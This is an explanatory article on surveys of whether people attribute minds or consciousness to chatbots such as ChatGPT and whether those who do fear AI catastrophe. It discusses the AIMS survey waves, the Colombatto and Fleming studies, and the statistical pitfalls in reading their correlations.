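# Surveys of whether people see minds in chatbots, and whether those who do fear AI catastrophe

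## What the surveys ask and what their numbers mean

Mind attribution, which psychologists also call mind perception, means saying or believing that something has mental capacities such as reasoning, feeling or wanting. It is one part of anthropomorphism, which is attributing human characteristics to nonhuman things. Since 2021, researchers have asked the public whether AI systems have minds. Many of the later questions concern ChatGPT and other chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to write text. The published share of people who see some kind of mind in these systems ranges from about one in ten to two in three, mostly because the questions differ.

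The survey answers have prompted two claims. The first is that heavier chatbot users see more mind in chatbots. The second is that this mind attribution goes with catastrophic concern, the belief or worry that AI could cause human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. Both claims drew attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, when millions of people began conversing with a machine. Not long before, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had declared the company's chatbot LaMDA sentient. According to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), public fear of AI as a threat to humanity also resurfaced in those months, partly because of an open letter that called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development.

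Long conversations with a chatbot might persuade people that it has a mind, or might familiarize them with the errors and stock phrases that show it is a machine. The psychologist Clara Colombatto told Imprint, a University of Waterloo student newspaper, in *Tool or conscious entity?* that she and her co-author had at first expected people who used chatbots more to attribute less consciousness to them. Yet *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a paper of May 2026, reports the finding that people more familiar with AI attribute more consciousness to it. Seeing a mind in a machine could also lead people to fear it, since a thing with aims can have bad ones, or to trust it, since a thing with feelings might care.

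### Having a mind and seeming to have one

Whether a chatbot has a mind is a separate question from whether people say it has one. Kang and Kim (2026), in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, call these the ontological and the attributional question. They point out that the answers can differ because the cues that sway people's judgment are not necessarily the features that would make a system conscious. They draw on an earlier survey in which 123 South Korean adults rated passages of chatbot text for perceived consciousness. Passages that seemed to express emotion, or to reflect on the writer's own thinking, affected the ratings more than displays of knowledge did, and the same cue could raise one respondent's rating and lower another's.

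Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that nobody can currently settle whether AI is conscious, because there is no accepted theory of consciousness even in humans, but that researchers can study people's perceptions of AI with existing methods. Even if 90% of respondents answered yes, a poll on the subject would be evidence about what the public believes, not about whether the machines are conscious.

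Not everyone who answers yes in these surveys believes that chatbots have minds, and the answer alone doesn't show who does. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, separates unironic attributions, which a person would stand by on reflection, from ironic ones, like talk about what a character in a novel wants. Lemoine, who sought legal representation for LaMDA, plainly meant it. Users of a companion app (a chatbot that a company sells as a friend, partner or character, such as Replika or Character.AI) may be half playing, and may not be sure themselves whether they mean it.

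### Agency and experience

Much of the vocabulary in these surveys comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), an online study at Harvard. It tested whether people perceive minds along a single dimension, from less mind to more, or along several. It presented respondents with 13 characters: seven living humans, including a fetus, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent; a frog, a dog and a chimpanzee; a dead woman; God; and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responds to people with gaze, facial expressions and babble.

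Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, or a personal judgment, such as which character it would be more painful to harm. Respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters on a five-point scale, judging, for instance, whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was more capable of feeling pain. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

The researchers then averaged the answers into one score per character for each capacity and ran a factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many measures that rise and fall together. If the characters that score high on fear also score high on hunger and pain, one dimension can stand in for all three. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the differences among the characters:

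- Experience, the group of capacities to do with feeling: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy.
- Agency, the group to do with thinking, planning, choosing and acting on goals: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

God scored high on agency and low on experience, and the robot, Kismet, showed the same pattern less extremely. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), Kismet's agency score fell between the chimpanzee's and the five-year-old's, while its experience score was about the same as a dead person's.

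Experience accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings and agency for 8%. Those percentages fit the first stage of the calculation, where the leading dimension captures everything the capacities have in common. At that stage, a single scale from less mind to more accounts for most of the ranking. Rotation then redraws the dimensions so that each lines up with its own cluster of capacities. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) reports loadings, which measure how strongly each capacity goes with each dimension. They imply that after rotation the two dimensions share the variance almost equally, at about 48% each. Hunger loads .97 on experience and .15 on agency, while self-control loads .18 and .97. Consciousness loads .71 and .69, so it belongs to both, perhaps partly because respondents read a definition that joined having experiences to being aware of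 things.

Other psychologists have proposed one, three or five dimensions, but the same two have been found for chatbots. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 US adults rate ChatGPT on 20 mental states and again found two clusters. The average rating was 59 out of 100 for "intelligence", their label for something close to agency, and 12 for experience. Their result is also more directly relevant to the two claims, because they looked at how respondents differ in their view of one system, whereas Gray and colleagues showed how the public sees differences between characters.

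Agency and experience are also tied to different moral judgments. In the Harvard study, people thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death, and they found it more painful to harm characters with more experience. If seeing a mind in AI makes people fear it, the likelier reason is that they see agency, because a system that plans and chooses can do harm on its own. A survey that covers only feelings could miss this link.

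### Four questions that sound alike

Respondents may grant a chatbot one mental capacity and deny it another, so the exact question matters. The table sets out four ideas that people conflate in everyday talk.

| Idea | Meaning | Sample question | Asked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience | Having experiences that feel like something to the one who has them | Rate ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences") | Colombatto and colleagues |
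| Sentience | The capacity for good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering | Are any robots or AIs that currently exist sentient? (yes, no, not sure) | Anthis and colleagues |
| Understanding | Grasping what something means, beyond handling the words | How capable are current large language models of understanding human values? (0 to 100) | Anthis and colleagues |
| Intention | Having aims and acting to reach them | To what extent does the average AI have intentions? (0 to 10) | Anthis and colleagues |

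Sentience is narrower than phenomenal consciousness. A creature that experienced colours but never felt pleasure or pain would be phenomenally conscious without being sentient. Understanding and intention may not require feeling at all. Shevlin, for example, discusses belief, desire and intention in AI without presupposing consciousness.

People drew such distinctions before ChatGPT existed. For *People's self-reported encounters of Perceiving Mind in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Shank and Gott asked US crowd workers in 2018 to describe an encounter with an AI that had seemed to plan, remember, control something or act surprisingly, and then to rate the AI's mental capacities from 1 to 5. The average was 3.29 for "can plan actions", 2.65 for "can reason", 2.48 for "has intentions" and 1.48 for emotional pain or pleasure. Participants had chosen encounters that seemed mind-like, so the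 averages are weak evidence of opinion about AI in general, but they follow the familiar order, with planning and reasoning rated above emotion.

"Use" and "fear" in the two claims can also mean several things. Colombatto and colleagues asked separately how often people used digital assistants such as Siri, companion apps, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, with answers from more than once a day to never. Anthis and colleagues run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), a series of surveys of US adults that the Sentience Institute began in 2021. They ask whether AIs may be harmful to the respondent, to people in the USA or to future generations. These questions measure perceived threat, and someone who expects to lose a job to AI can agree with all of them. In a 2023 supplement they also asked whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, which measures catastrophic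 concern specifically.

### A questionnaire about mountains and televisions

People differ in how readily they see minds in things, whatever they think of chatbots. In *Who Sees Human?* (2010), Adam Waytz, John Cacioppo and Nicholas Epley presented a questionnaire to measure this tendency. They found that the differences between people are stable and predict how much moral concern, trust and responsibility a person gives a nonhuman agent, and how much it influences them.

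HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) gives the full list of items, with five questions on animals and ten on other things. One question is "To what extent does the average mountain have free will?", and others are about the emotions of a television set and the intentions of the wind. Respondents answer from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very much). Fifteen further items are about non-mental qualities, such as how lethargic the average camera is. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* explains that these serve as a control, measuring how readily a person attributes qualities of any kind.

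Several surveys of AI borrow questions from the scale. Anthis and colleagues reused those on whether the average robot has consciousness and whether the average computer has a mind of its own, and inserted "digital simulation" and "AI" into others. Reusing questions makes results comparable across years but less precise, since a question about the average computer may make people think of a laptop. The scale also suggests another explanation for any link between the answers. Someone who suspects that the wind has intentions will probably suspect the same of ChatGPT, however often they use it.

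### Correlations and coefficients

A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two answers rise and fall together across people. When r is negative, one answer tends to fall as the other rises. In 1988, the statistician Jacob Cohen suggested treating .10 as small, .30 as medium and .50 as large. *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers* objects that these benchmarks were based on impression rather than systematic data. Many psychologists now count .20 as medium and .30 as large.

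Suppose that chatbot use and mind attribution correlated at .20 and that both followed a bell curve. Of the half of the public that uses chatbots more, about 56% would also be in the half that sees more mind in them, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of .10 the figure would be 53%, and at .50 it would be 67%. A correlation of .20 can be real but nearly useless for guessing what any one user thinks. Statistical significance doesn't show that a correlation is large, since in a sample of 1,000 anything beyond about .06 passes the usual test.

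What people say about a chatbot may not match how they use it. In a study by Colombatto and colleagues, participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general (r = .25). But when the same people took a quiz on countries' populations and could change their answers after seeing advice they believed came from ChatGPT, those who rated it as more conscious followed the advice slightly less (r = −.10, barely distinguishable from zero).

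The Harvard study found much larger correlations than these: .82 between agency and deserving punishment, and .85 between experience and reluctance to harm. The two sets are not comparable, because Gray and colleagues correlated averages across 13 characters as different as a frog and God, and averaging removes most of the noise in individual answers.

A regression coefficient is the average difference, in points, in one answer when another is one point higher and the other factors in the calculation stay the same. Colombatto and colleagues predicted people's consciousness ratings for ChatGPT from their ratings of its experience and its intelligence, all on scales of 1 to 100. The coefficient was 1.48 for experience and 0.16 for intelligence. If two people gave the same intelligence rating but one rated experience 10 points higher, that person would tend to rate consciousness about 15 points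 higher. The coefficient for experience does not hold for everyone, because their model also lets it shrink a little as intelligence ratings rise. If experience were rated on a 10-point scale, the same relation would produce a coefficient roughly ten times as large, so coefficients from surveys with different scales cannot be compared directly.

### Who answers, and what a single survey can show

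A representative sample resembles the population in the ways that matter, while a convenience sample consists of whoever was easy to reach. Gray and colleagues had a convenience sample of volunteers who followed links from other research groups and from lists of psychology studies. The polling organisation Pew uses a stricter method. It draws households at random from address databases and invites them by mail, according to *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

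AIMS lies in between. Anthis and colleagues recruit from commercial panels that people sign up for, match the sample to the census on age, gender, race, income and education, and then weight the answers to reduce the remaining imbalances. They put the margin of error for about 1,100 people at plus or minus 3 percentage points. Weighting cannot correct for differences beyond these traits, and people who take surveys online may well use chatbots more than other people do.

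Some panel members also answer falsely. In one opt-in survey, Pew Research Center found that 12% of adults under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share of Americans is close to zero. Another Pew study put bogus respondents at 4% to 7% of opt-in polls and found that they lean towards positive answers. A few percentage points of false yeses matter a good deal when measuring rare beliefs, such as the belief that ChatGPT is sentient. They may matter even more for the two claims, because someone who picks the top answer throughout will report heavy use, a conscious chatbot and a fear of extinction. Enough such people create a positive correlation that honest respondents do not show. Attention checks catch some of them. Ladak and colleagues dropped 133 of 1,108 participants this way.

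A one-time survey doesn't show what causes what, even with a sound sample, because it collects both answers at the same moment. If heavy users see more mind in chatbots, they may have come to that view through using them. Or people who already sensed a mind may have come back for the company, or younger people may be more likely both to use chatbots heavily and to see minds in them. Researchers can adjust for age or a questionnaire score in a regression, but not for anything they failed to measure. The link with fear is ambiguous in the same way, since frightened people may read more about AI and start to describe machines as having goals.

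Repeating the survey is of limited help in finding out whether using a chatbot changes what people attribute to it. Anthis and colleagues barred earlier participants from later waves, so their figures can show how opinion changed across the public but not how any one person's opinion changed after they started using a chatbot. To measure the effect of use, researchers have to randomly assign who uses a chatbot and survey the participants afterwards.

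## The US national surveys on sentient AI, 2021 to 2024

AIMS produced the first nationally representative figures on what Americans think about sentient AI, and it began a year before the release of ChatGPT. The Sentience Institute has repeated most of the questions since, so the series roughly shows how opinion changed as millions of people began using chatbots. The institute surveyed 1,232 adults in November and December 2021, 1,169 in April and May 2023, and 1,099 in November and December 2024. It ran another wave in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gave no results from it.

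### Samples, weights and definitions

The polling company Ipsos recruited the samples, with quotas to match the census. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) then weighted the answers by raking, as they describe in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. Raking corrects one trait at a time. If the sample has too few people without a degree, the program gives each of their answers more weight. That disturbs the balance of ages, so the program corrects the ages next, and it repeats the corrections until all the traits match the census.

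Weighting makes results noisier because a few people's answers count for a lot. After weighting, the 2021 sample of 1,232 people was about as precise as a sample of 942 that needed no weighting. The later samples were closer to the census before weighting, and their equivalent sizes were 1,109 and 1,023.

Respondents read definitions of the main terms. Sentience was "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". The term "robots/AIs" covered robots, virtual copies of human brains and computer programs that solve problems, with or without a body. A respondent who said that some existing AI is sentient could therefore have been thinking of ChatGPT, a humanoid robot from a video or something in a government laboratory.

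Respondents also answered about 50 other questions before the one on whether any existing AI is sentient, and many of those were about how people should treat sentient robots. Pauketat and colleagues accept that this probably implied that sentient AI is possible. It may have raised the number of people who said yes, but it should matter less for changes over time, since the questions stayed almost the same from wave to wave.

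### Ratings of thinking and feeling

Four questions measure mind attribution directly. They ask to what extent current robots/AIs have the capacity for thinking analytically, being rational, experiencing emotions and having feelings, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much). The first two are about thinking, which is part of agency, and the last two are about experience. None covers planning, choosing or pursuing aims, the side of agency that gives people most reason for fear. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis et al., 2024) gives the averages for the first two waves.

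| Capacity of current robots/AIs | Late 2021 | Spring 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | +4.4 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | +2.4 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | +2.5 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | +2.8 |

Respondents rated AI much higher for thinking than for feeling, as in Shank and Gott's 2018 study. The 2021 ratings were nonetheless higher than the researchers had predicted. The average of 34 for emotions could reflect many answers near zero and a minority near 100, or a large number of people choosing something around the middle because they didn't know, so it doesn't show that a third of Americans thought AI had emotions. On a similar scale, Colombatto and colleagues' respondents gave ChatGPT an average of only 12 for experience.

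The increase in analytic thinking is the best supported of the four. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023), the report on the second wave, compared 93 answers and combined scores with those of 2021. With that many comparisons, about five would pass the usual significance test by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter one. Nine changes passed, including the increases in analytic thinking and in the average of all four mind ratings, but the researchers concluded that opinion in 2023 was "largely consistent" with opinion in 2021.

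Anthis and colleagues later reported that the increases in emotions and feelings were also highly significant, with p-values below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if opinion had not changed. Those values look too small for the reported standard errors. If answers to the emotions question had a standard deviation of 30 points, which would be ordinary on a scale of 0 to 100, two samples of this size would differ by 2.5 points or more about 6% of the time by chance. The public probably did credit AI with somewhat more analytic ability after ChatGPT came out, but it is doubtful that people also saw more feeling in AI.

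People gave about the same answers in 2023 as in 2021 to two questions adapted from the anthropomorphism questionnaire, which asked to what extent the average robot has consciousness and the average AI has intentions. Answers about robots may not have changed because ChatGPT is not a robot. The lack of change in answers about AI's intentions is harder to explain, and that question is the closest these waves come to asking whether AI has goals of its own.

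By late 2024 the increase in mind ratings had disappeared. The average of the four ratings was 45.5 in 2021, about 48.5 in 2023, and 45.6 in the third wave, according to Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes Compared to a Nationally Representative Sample*. The 2024 average is unweighted and the earlier ones are weighted, but the 2024 sample needed so little weighting that this difference is unlikely to explain a fall of three points. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain it, since the fall is about three times its standard error.

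This is weak evidence against the idea that using chatbots leads people to see minds in them. ChatGPT had many more users at the end of 2024 than in the spring of 2023, so if use had a strong effect, the average should have gone up. But the novelty had also worn off by then, and a survey of the whole public can't separate the effect of use from the effect of fading novelty. Pauketat and colleagues advise caution in reading trends from so few waves.

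### Belief that sentient AI already exists

Respondents also answered a direct question about whether any existing AI is sentient. In 2023, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% said they were not sure. In 2024, the figures were 17%, 45% and 38%. These differences are within the margin of error of about 3 points. Pauketat and colleagues also did not list this belief among the notable changes between 2021 and 2023, although ChatGPT was released during that period.

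Because many respondents were unsure, the same result can be described in quite different ways. In 2023, fewer than one in five Americans said that sentient AI exists, but well under half said that it doesn't. Most of those who said yes may not have been thinking of chatbots. In a supplementary survey that summer, only 10% said that ChatGPT is sentient, according to Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety*.

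Many people who did not call any existing AI sentient still rated it above zero for having feelings, even though the survey used "sentience" to mean feelings such as happiness and suffering. The overall average rating was 36.5 out of 100. Even if the 18.8% who called some existing AI sentient had all given it 100, everyone else would have had to average nearly 22 to produce that figure. Some of them may think a machine has a trace of feeling, but not enough to count as sentient. Others may have been reluctant to choose the very end of the scale.

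Expectations about the future shifted more than beliefs about the present. Between 2021 and 2023, respondents raised their estimates of how likely sentient AI is within the next 100 years, one of nine changes that passed the stricter test. The median guess of how long it would take fell from 10 years to 5, but this change did not pass the test. In 2024, 35% thought AI could someday be sentient, 25% thought it never could, and 40% were unsure.

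### Perceived threat rose

Perceived threat, which AIMS measures with three statements about possible harm, rose between the first two waves. The share who agreed that AI may harm them personally rose from 50.7% in 2021 to 58.7% in 2023, and the share who agreed that it may harm future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%. In 2021, 64.5% agreed that AI may harm people in the USA, according to Pauketat and colleagues' summary of the first wave.

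These percentages exclude people who chose "no opinion", about 11% on average for the threat questions in 2021. Among all respondents that year, the share who saw a possible harm to themselves was closer to 45%. The percentages also include people who only "somewhat" agreed, and none of the three statements mentions extinction.

Perceived threat rose more than the mind ratings did, and its increase was among the changes that passed the stricter test. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that fast progress in AI and heavier media coverage of its dangers contributed. Respondents in 2023 reported reading and watching more about AI than those in 2021, and the second wave began weeks after the open letter calling for a pause.

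In 2024 the average answer to the three threat statements was 4.72 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). This leans somewhat toward agreement, but an average can't be compared directly with the earlier percentages. Support for a global ban on developing sentience in AI is a better guide to the trend. It rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. People might want a ban for the sake of the machines, so this is not a pure measure of fear, but it suggests that wariness of AI kept growing after 2023, while the mind ratings went back down.

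### What follows from the two trends

We can fairly safely conclude from these figures that people did not need to believe in sentient AI to feel threatened by AI. In 2023, about three in four of those with an opinion thought that AI may harm future generations, while fewer than one in five respondents thought that any existing AI is sentient. Assuming that about as many people had no opinion as in 2021, more than 70% of those who felt threatened were not convinced that any existing AI is sentient, even if everyone who was convinced felt threatened.

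A spread of belief in current sentience is also unlikely to have caused the increase in perceived threat, because the share of the public who held that belief, about a fifth, did not visibly grow. If those people came to find the minds they saw more frightening, that could explain part of the increase but hardly all of it.

The trends don't show whether the people who see minds in AI are the same people who fear it. Suppose that 19% of the public believe some AI is sentient and 51% feel personally threatened, which is close to the AIMS figures. That 51% could be made up of 80% of the believers and 44% of everyone else, or of 20% of the believers and 58% of everyone else. Belief goes with more fear in the first case and with less in the second. In either case, the share who feel threatened could rise by eight points without any change in who believes what. Only a comparison between respondents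 in the same survey can show which case is closer to the truth.

The same problem affects the period from 2021 to 2023, when the mind ratings and perceived threat both rose. With only two points in time, any two things that rose will appear linked. News about ChatGPT could have persuaded people that AI is cleverer and, separately, that it is more dangerous. Or people could have become afraid because AI seemed cleverer. The second explanation fits the fact that analytic thinking rose the most of the four ratings, but it fits less well with the flat answers on intentions and the drop in mind ratings by 2024.

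The sentience question is also about AI that exists now, whereas people who worry about future generations are presumably thinking of AI that doesn't exist yet. Someone can be sure that ChatGPT feels nothing and still fear a later system that has feelings or aims of its own. The rising estimates of how likely sentient AI is within a century are compatible with a link between expecting sentient AI and fearing it, which the question on existing AI wouldn't detect.

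### How often people interact with AI

AIMS has one question on frequency of use, about how often people interact with AI or robotic devices that respond to them and "can choose their own behavior". This is a poor measure of chatbot use because it covers robot vacuum cleaners and voice assistants, and someone who types into ChatGPT every day may not think of it as a device. The 2024 answers averaged 1.22 with a standard deviation of 1.70. With an average that low and a spread that wide, a large share of people must have chosen the lowest answer. Two years after ChatGPT's release, only 29% of the same sample said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI.

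The wording also makes the measure of use depend partly on mind attribution. If two people talk to the same voice assistant every morning, the one who thinks it chooses its own behaviour will report daily interaction, while the one who thinks it follows a program may report none. The item would then correlate positively with mind attribution even if use had no effect on people's views.

In the 2021 data, Pauketat and colleagues tested what predicted six scores for how people regard AI, including the average of the four mind ratings. Owning an AI or robotic device predicted none of the six. Exposure to AI predicted five, but the exposure score averages how often people interact with AI and how often they read or watch things about it, from science fiction to journal papers. The researchers take this as a sign that stories and information shape opinion more than owning a device does. It could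 equally mean that people who already find artificial minds plausible seek out films and articles about them.

Some of the better predictors had little to do with AI products. The researchers asked people whether artificial beings contain a spirit, and whether the spirits of human, natural and artificial beings can interact. Agreement with these statements predicted the scores more strongly and consistently than the general tendency to anthropomorphize technology did. This supports the suspicion that such surveys partly measure a wider outlook that people had before they used a chatbot.

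Pauketat and colleagues also gave the third wave's questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. In this group, 64% had conversed with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the national sample, and 31% worked with AI, compared with 19%. Their four mind ratings averaged 40.6, five points below the national sample, and only 11% believed that sentient AI exists. On the face of it, people more familiar with AI see less mind in it.

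Among individuals, however, more exposure to AI went with higher scores. To find out why the two groups differed, the researchers used Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which divides the gap between two averages into a part due to the make-up of the groups and an unexplained part. For each trait, it multiplies the difference between the groups by the trait's regression coefficient. Exposure to AI accounted for −27.6% of the five-point gap, or about −1.4 points. The figure is negative because the Prolific group's greater exposure should have put it 1.4 points ahead of the national sample, but it was five points behind.

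The groups differed by a little under half a point on the exposure scale, so one extra point of exposure went with about 3 more points of mind attribution out of 100, or very roughly a correlation of .2, when the other traits in the model stayed the same. The same calculation gives about 0.2 points less perceived threat on the seven-point scale for each extra point of exposure. But people who had had more kinds of experience with AI, such as talking with it or seeing someone abuse a robot, appear to have felt more threatened.

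In the same data, people with more exposure to AI attributed more mind to it, but the Prolific sample, which had more exposure than the national sample, attributed less. Some other difference between the samples must explain this, and the researchers could not identify it. Prolific participants were more liberal, less religious and better educated, but the traits in the model explained none of the gap in mind attribution. One possibility is that some members of the national sample tend to agree with whatever they read. This would explain why that sample scored higher on all six measures the researchers compared, including mind attribution, moral concern for AI and perceived threat. Pauketat and colleagues trust the national sample more because it matches the census on education, income, age and sex. However, habitual agreement in that sample would inflate any link between mind attribution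 and perceived threat.

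## The surveys that asked whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences

AIMS asked about robots and AIs in general, but in July 2023 Clara Colombatto, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, and Stephen Fleming, a cognitive neuroscientist at University College London, asked ordinary people about ChatGPT by name. *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) found that most respondents did not rule out that ChatGPT has phenomenal consciousness, and that more frequent users rated it as more conscious. The second finding is the main source of the claim that heavier users see more mind in chatbots. The results of a follow-up the next year are easier to reconcile with that finding than they first appear.

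### The first survey

Colombatto and Fleming surveyed 300 US residents, chosen to roughly match the population in age and gender. After reading a short description of ChatGPT, respondents rated its capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (clearly conscious). A third chose 1, and the average rating was 25.56.

Headlines focused on the other two thirds. University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) reported that most people say yes, and quoted Colombatto as saying that AI consciousness "is already a reality" for most of the public. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* went further, reporting that most people believe chatbots have conscious experiences "just like humans". Its headline also referred to ChatGPT users, although the sample came from the general population.

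The ratings support a much weaker claim, because the 67% includes everyone who chose 2 or higher. The average rating in that group works out to about 38. The overall average was 25.56, so fewer than half of respondents can have chosen a number above the midpoint, and the real share was probably much smaller. It is also unclear what respondents meant by a rating of 20 or 30. Live Science describes the scale as measuring confidence, from certainty that ChatGPT is not conscious to certainty that it is. In her interview with Imprint, Colombatto described it as measuring how conscious people think ChatGPT is, with some attributing "a little bit of consciousness" to it and others as much as a human has.

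Respondents also rated ChatGPT on other mental states, such as planning, reasoning and feeling emotions. Those who rated it as more conscious also gave it higher ratings for the states that people usually connect with subjective experience. This suggests that they understood the question at least roughly, and did not take "conscious" to mean "clever". But according to Live Science, the researchers said that non-experts do not understand phenomenal consciousness the way a neuroscientist or psychologist does.

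The two researchers had expected the opposite result on use. Neither the university's announcement nor Live Science's article includes the strength of the relation. In a sample of 300, a correlation has to reach about .11 to pass the usual significance test, so this one was probably at least that large.

Colombatto told Imprint that the researchers don't know which factor influences the other. But the university's announcement quotes her as saying the results show how "a conversation alone" can lead people to think that a very different kind of agent has a mind. The survey can't show that, because no participants talked to ChatGPT as part of it.

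Other writers have since generalized the finding beyond ChatGPT. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, for example, describes it as an effect of familiarity with AI systems. The follow-up gives reason to doubt this wider claim, because the relation was very different for different kinds of AI.

### The follow-up in 2024

In July and August 2024 Colombatto and Fleming, now joined by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, repeated the consciousness question as part of a study of trust. They recruited US residents through Prolific and again matched the sample to the census on age and gender. They had planned for 200 participants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .20. The results from the first 200 didn't clearly show whether people who see ChatGPT as conscious follow its advice, which was the study's main question. So they registered a new plan and added people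 in batches of 50 until they reached 500.

Looking at results before deciding whether to collect more data makes false positives more likely, so Colombatto and colleagues report Bayes factors alongside the usual significance tests. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probability of the data under one hypothesis to their probability under another. A factor of 10 in favour of a correlation means the data are ten times as likely if there is a correlation as if there is none.

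They excluded 90 of the 500 participants, 82 of them for failing check questions, which left 410 people with an average age of 47. Of these, 42.7% gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness, compared with 33% the year before. The average rating fell from 25.56 to 21.51. The median was 6, so half the sample gave a rating between 1 and 6.

The increase in flat denials is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, while the fall in the average is borderline. The average fell because more people ruled out consciousness altogether. Among those who chose anything above 1, it barely changed, from about 38 in 2023 to about 37 in 2024.

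Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the two samples differed. They doubt that growing use of ChatGPT lowered the ratings, since the first survey had linked use with higher ratings. The later survey also excluded 82 people who failed attention checks, which may have removed some careless high ratings. Those checks were part of a quiz that the 2023 survey did not include. Opinion may also have shifted, as the AIMS mind ratings fell too between spring 2023 and late 2024.

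The quiz also affected the comparison with 2023. A random half of the participants took the quiz first, saw answers they believed came from ChatGPT, and then rated its consciousness at 24.2 on average. The other half rated ChatGPT before the quiz and gave an average of 18.7. Their situation was closer to that of the 2023 respondents, so the like-for-like fall was nearer to seven points than four.

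Because chance decided who saw the supposed answers first, comparing the two halves is also a small experiment. Seeing even a series of one-word answers might make ChatGPT seem slightly more conscious, but the evidence is thin. The difference only just passes the usual test for statistical significance (p = .045), and the Bayes factor of 0.76 slightly favours no difference.

### Use of companion apps, chatbots and assistants

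At the end of the study, participants reported how often they used digital assistants, chatbots and companion apps, which the question described as "social AI applications such as Replika, Character AI, Talkie, Digi". The researchers coded the eight possible answers from 0 (never) to 7 (more than once a day). They used all three frequencies in one regression to predict the consciousness rating for ChatGPT.

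| Kind of AI | Median answer | Change in consciousness rating per step of use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion apps | Never used | +4.50 points | 3.24 to 5.76 |
| Chatbots | About once a week | +0.30 points | −1.01 to 1.60 |
| Digital assistants | About once a day | −0.02 points | −1.27 to 1.24 |

By these coefficients, a person who used companion apps more than once a day would rate ChatGPT about 31 points higher than a person who had never used one, if both used chatbots and assistants equally often. The same difference in chatbot use would be associated with a rating only 2 points higher. With the other kinds of use held constant, the correlation between companion-app use and the rating is about .33, which is large for this kind of research.

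The coefficient for chatbots is indistinguishable from zero (p = .656), but a relation is still possible. The upper end of its interval, 1.60 points per step, would mean a difference of 11 points between people who never use chatbots and people who use them several times a day. The interval rules out an effect anywhere near as large as the one for companion apps.

All of these analyses were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to them in advance. The companion-app result is still unlikely to be due to chance, since its Bayes factor is about ten billion. Its interpretation is less certain, because the study was not designed to find out why companion-app users answer differently.

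### Why the two results on use differ

Chatbot use predicted consciousness ratings in 2023 but apparently stopped doing so in 2024. However, the 2024 coefficient reflects a narrower comparison, between people who use companion apps and assistants equally often and differ only in how much they use chatbots. If heavy chatbot users also tend to be heavy companion-app users, most of the association that the two kinds of use share with the ratings is counted in the companion-app coefficient, because companion-app use predicts the ratings better.

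The published figures allow an estimate of how much the three kinds of use overlap. When predictors overlap, a regression estimates their separate effects less precisely, so the standard errors grow. Here they are about 16% to 27% larger than they would be if the three kinds of use were unrelated. This implies a correlation of about .5 between using chatbots and using companion apps. Chatbot use on its own would then correlate with the consciousness rating at about .2.

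This is a rough reconstruction from rounded numbers, but a correlation of .2 would have been clearly significant in the first survey too, and it is about as strong as the link between AI exposure and mind attribution in the 2024 AIMS data. The follow-up data therefore probably contain the same positive relation as the first survey. People who use chatbots more seem to see a little more consciousness in ChatGPT, mainly because more of them also say they use companion apps.

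The explanation then has to come from companion apps, but the data on their use look odd. At least half of the sample had never used one, yet the whole sample averaged 1.68 on the 0-to-7 scale. The people who had used one must therefore have averaged more than 3, where 3 stands for about once a month. The published average and spread also imply that at least 7% of participants used companion apps once a week or more, and the real figure is likely to be higher.

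That is a lot compared with other surveys. In March 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 US adults, for the research group Epoch AI, which AI services they had used in the past week. Only 1% named Character.AI, while 31% named ChatGPT. Including other companion apps would raise the 1% somewhat, and people on Prolific use AI more than the public does. In the 2024 sample, at least half used chatbots about once a week or more. Even so, these differences seem too small to explain a figure of 7% or more two years earlier, so some participants probably misunderstood the question or answered it falsely.

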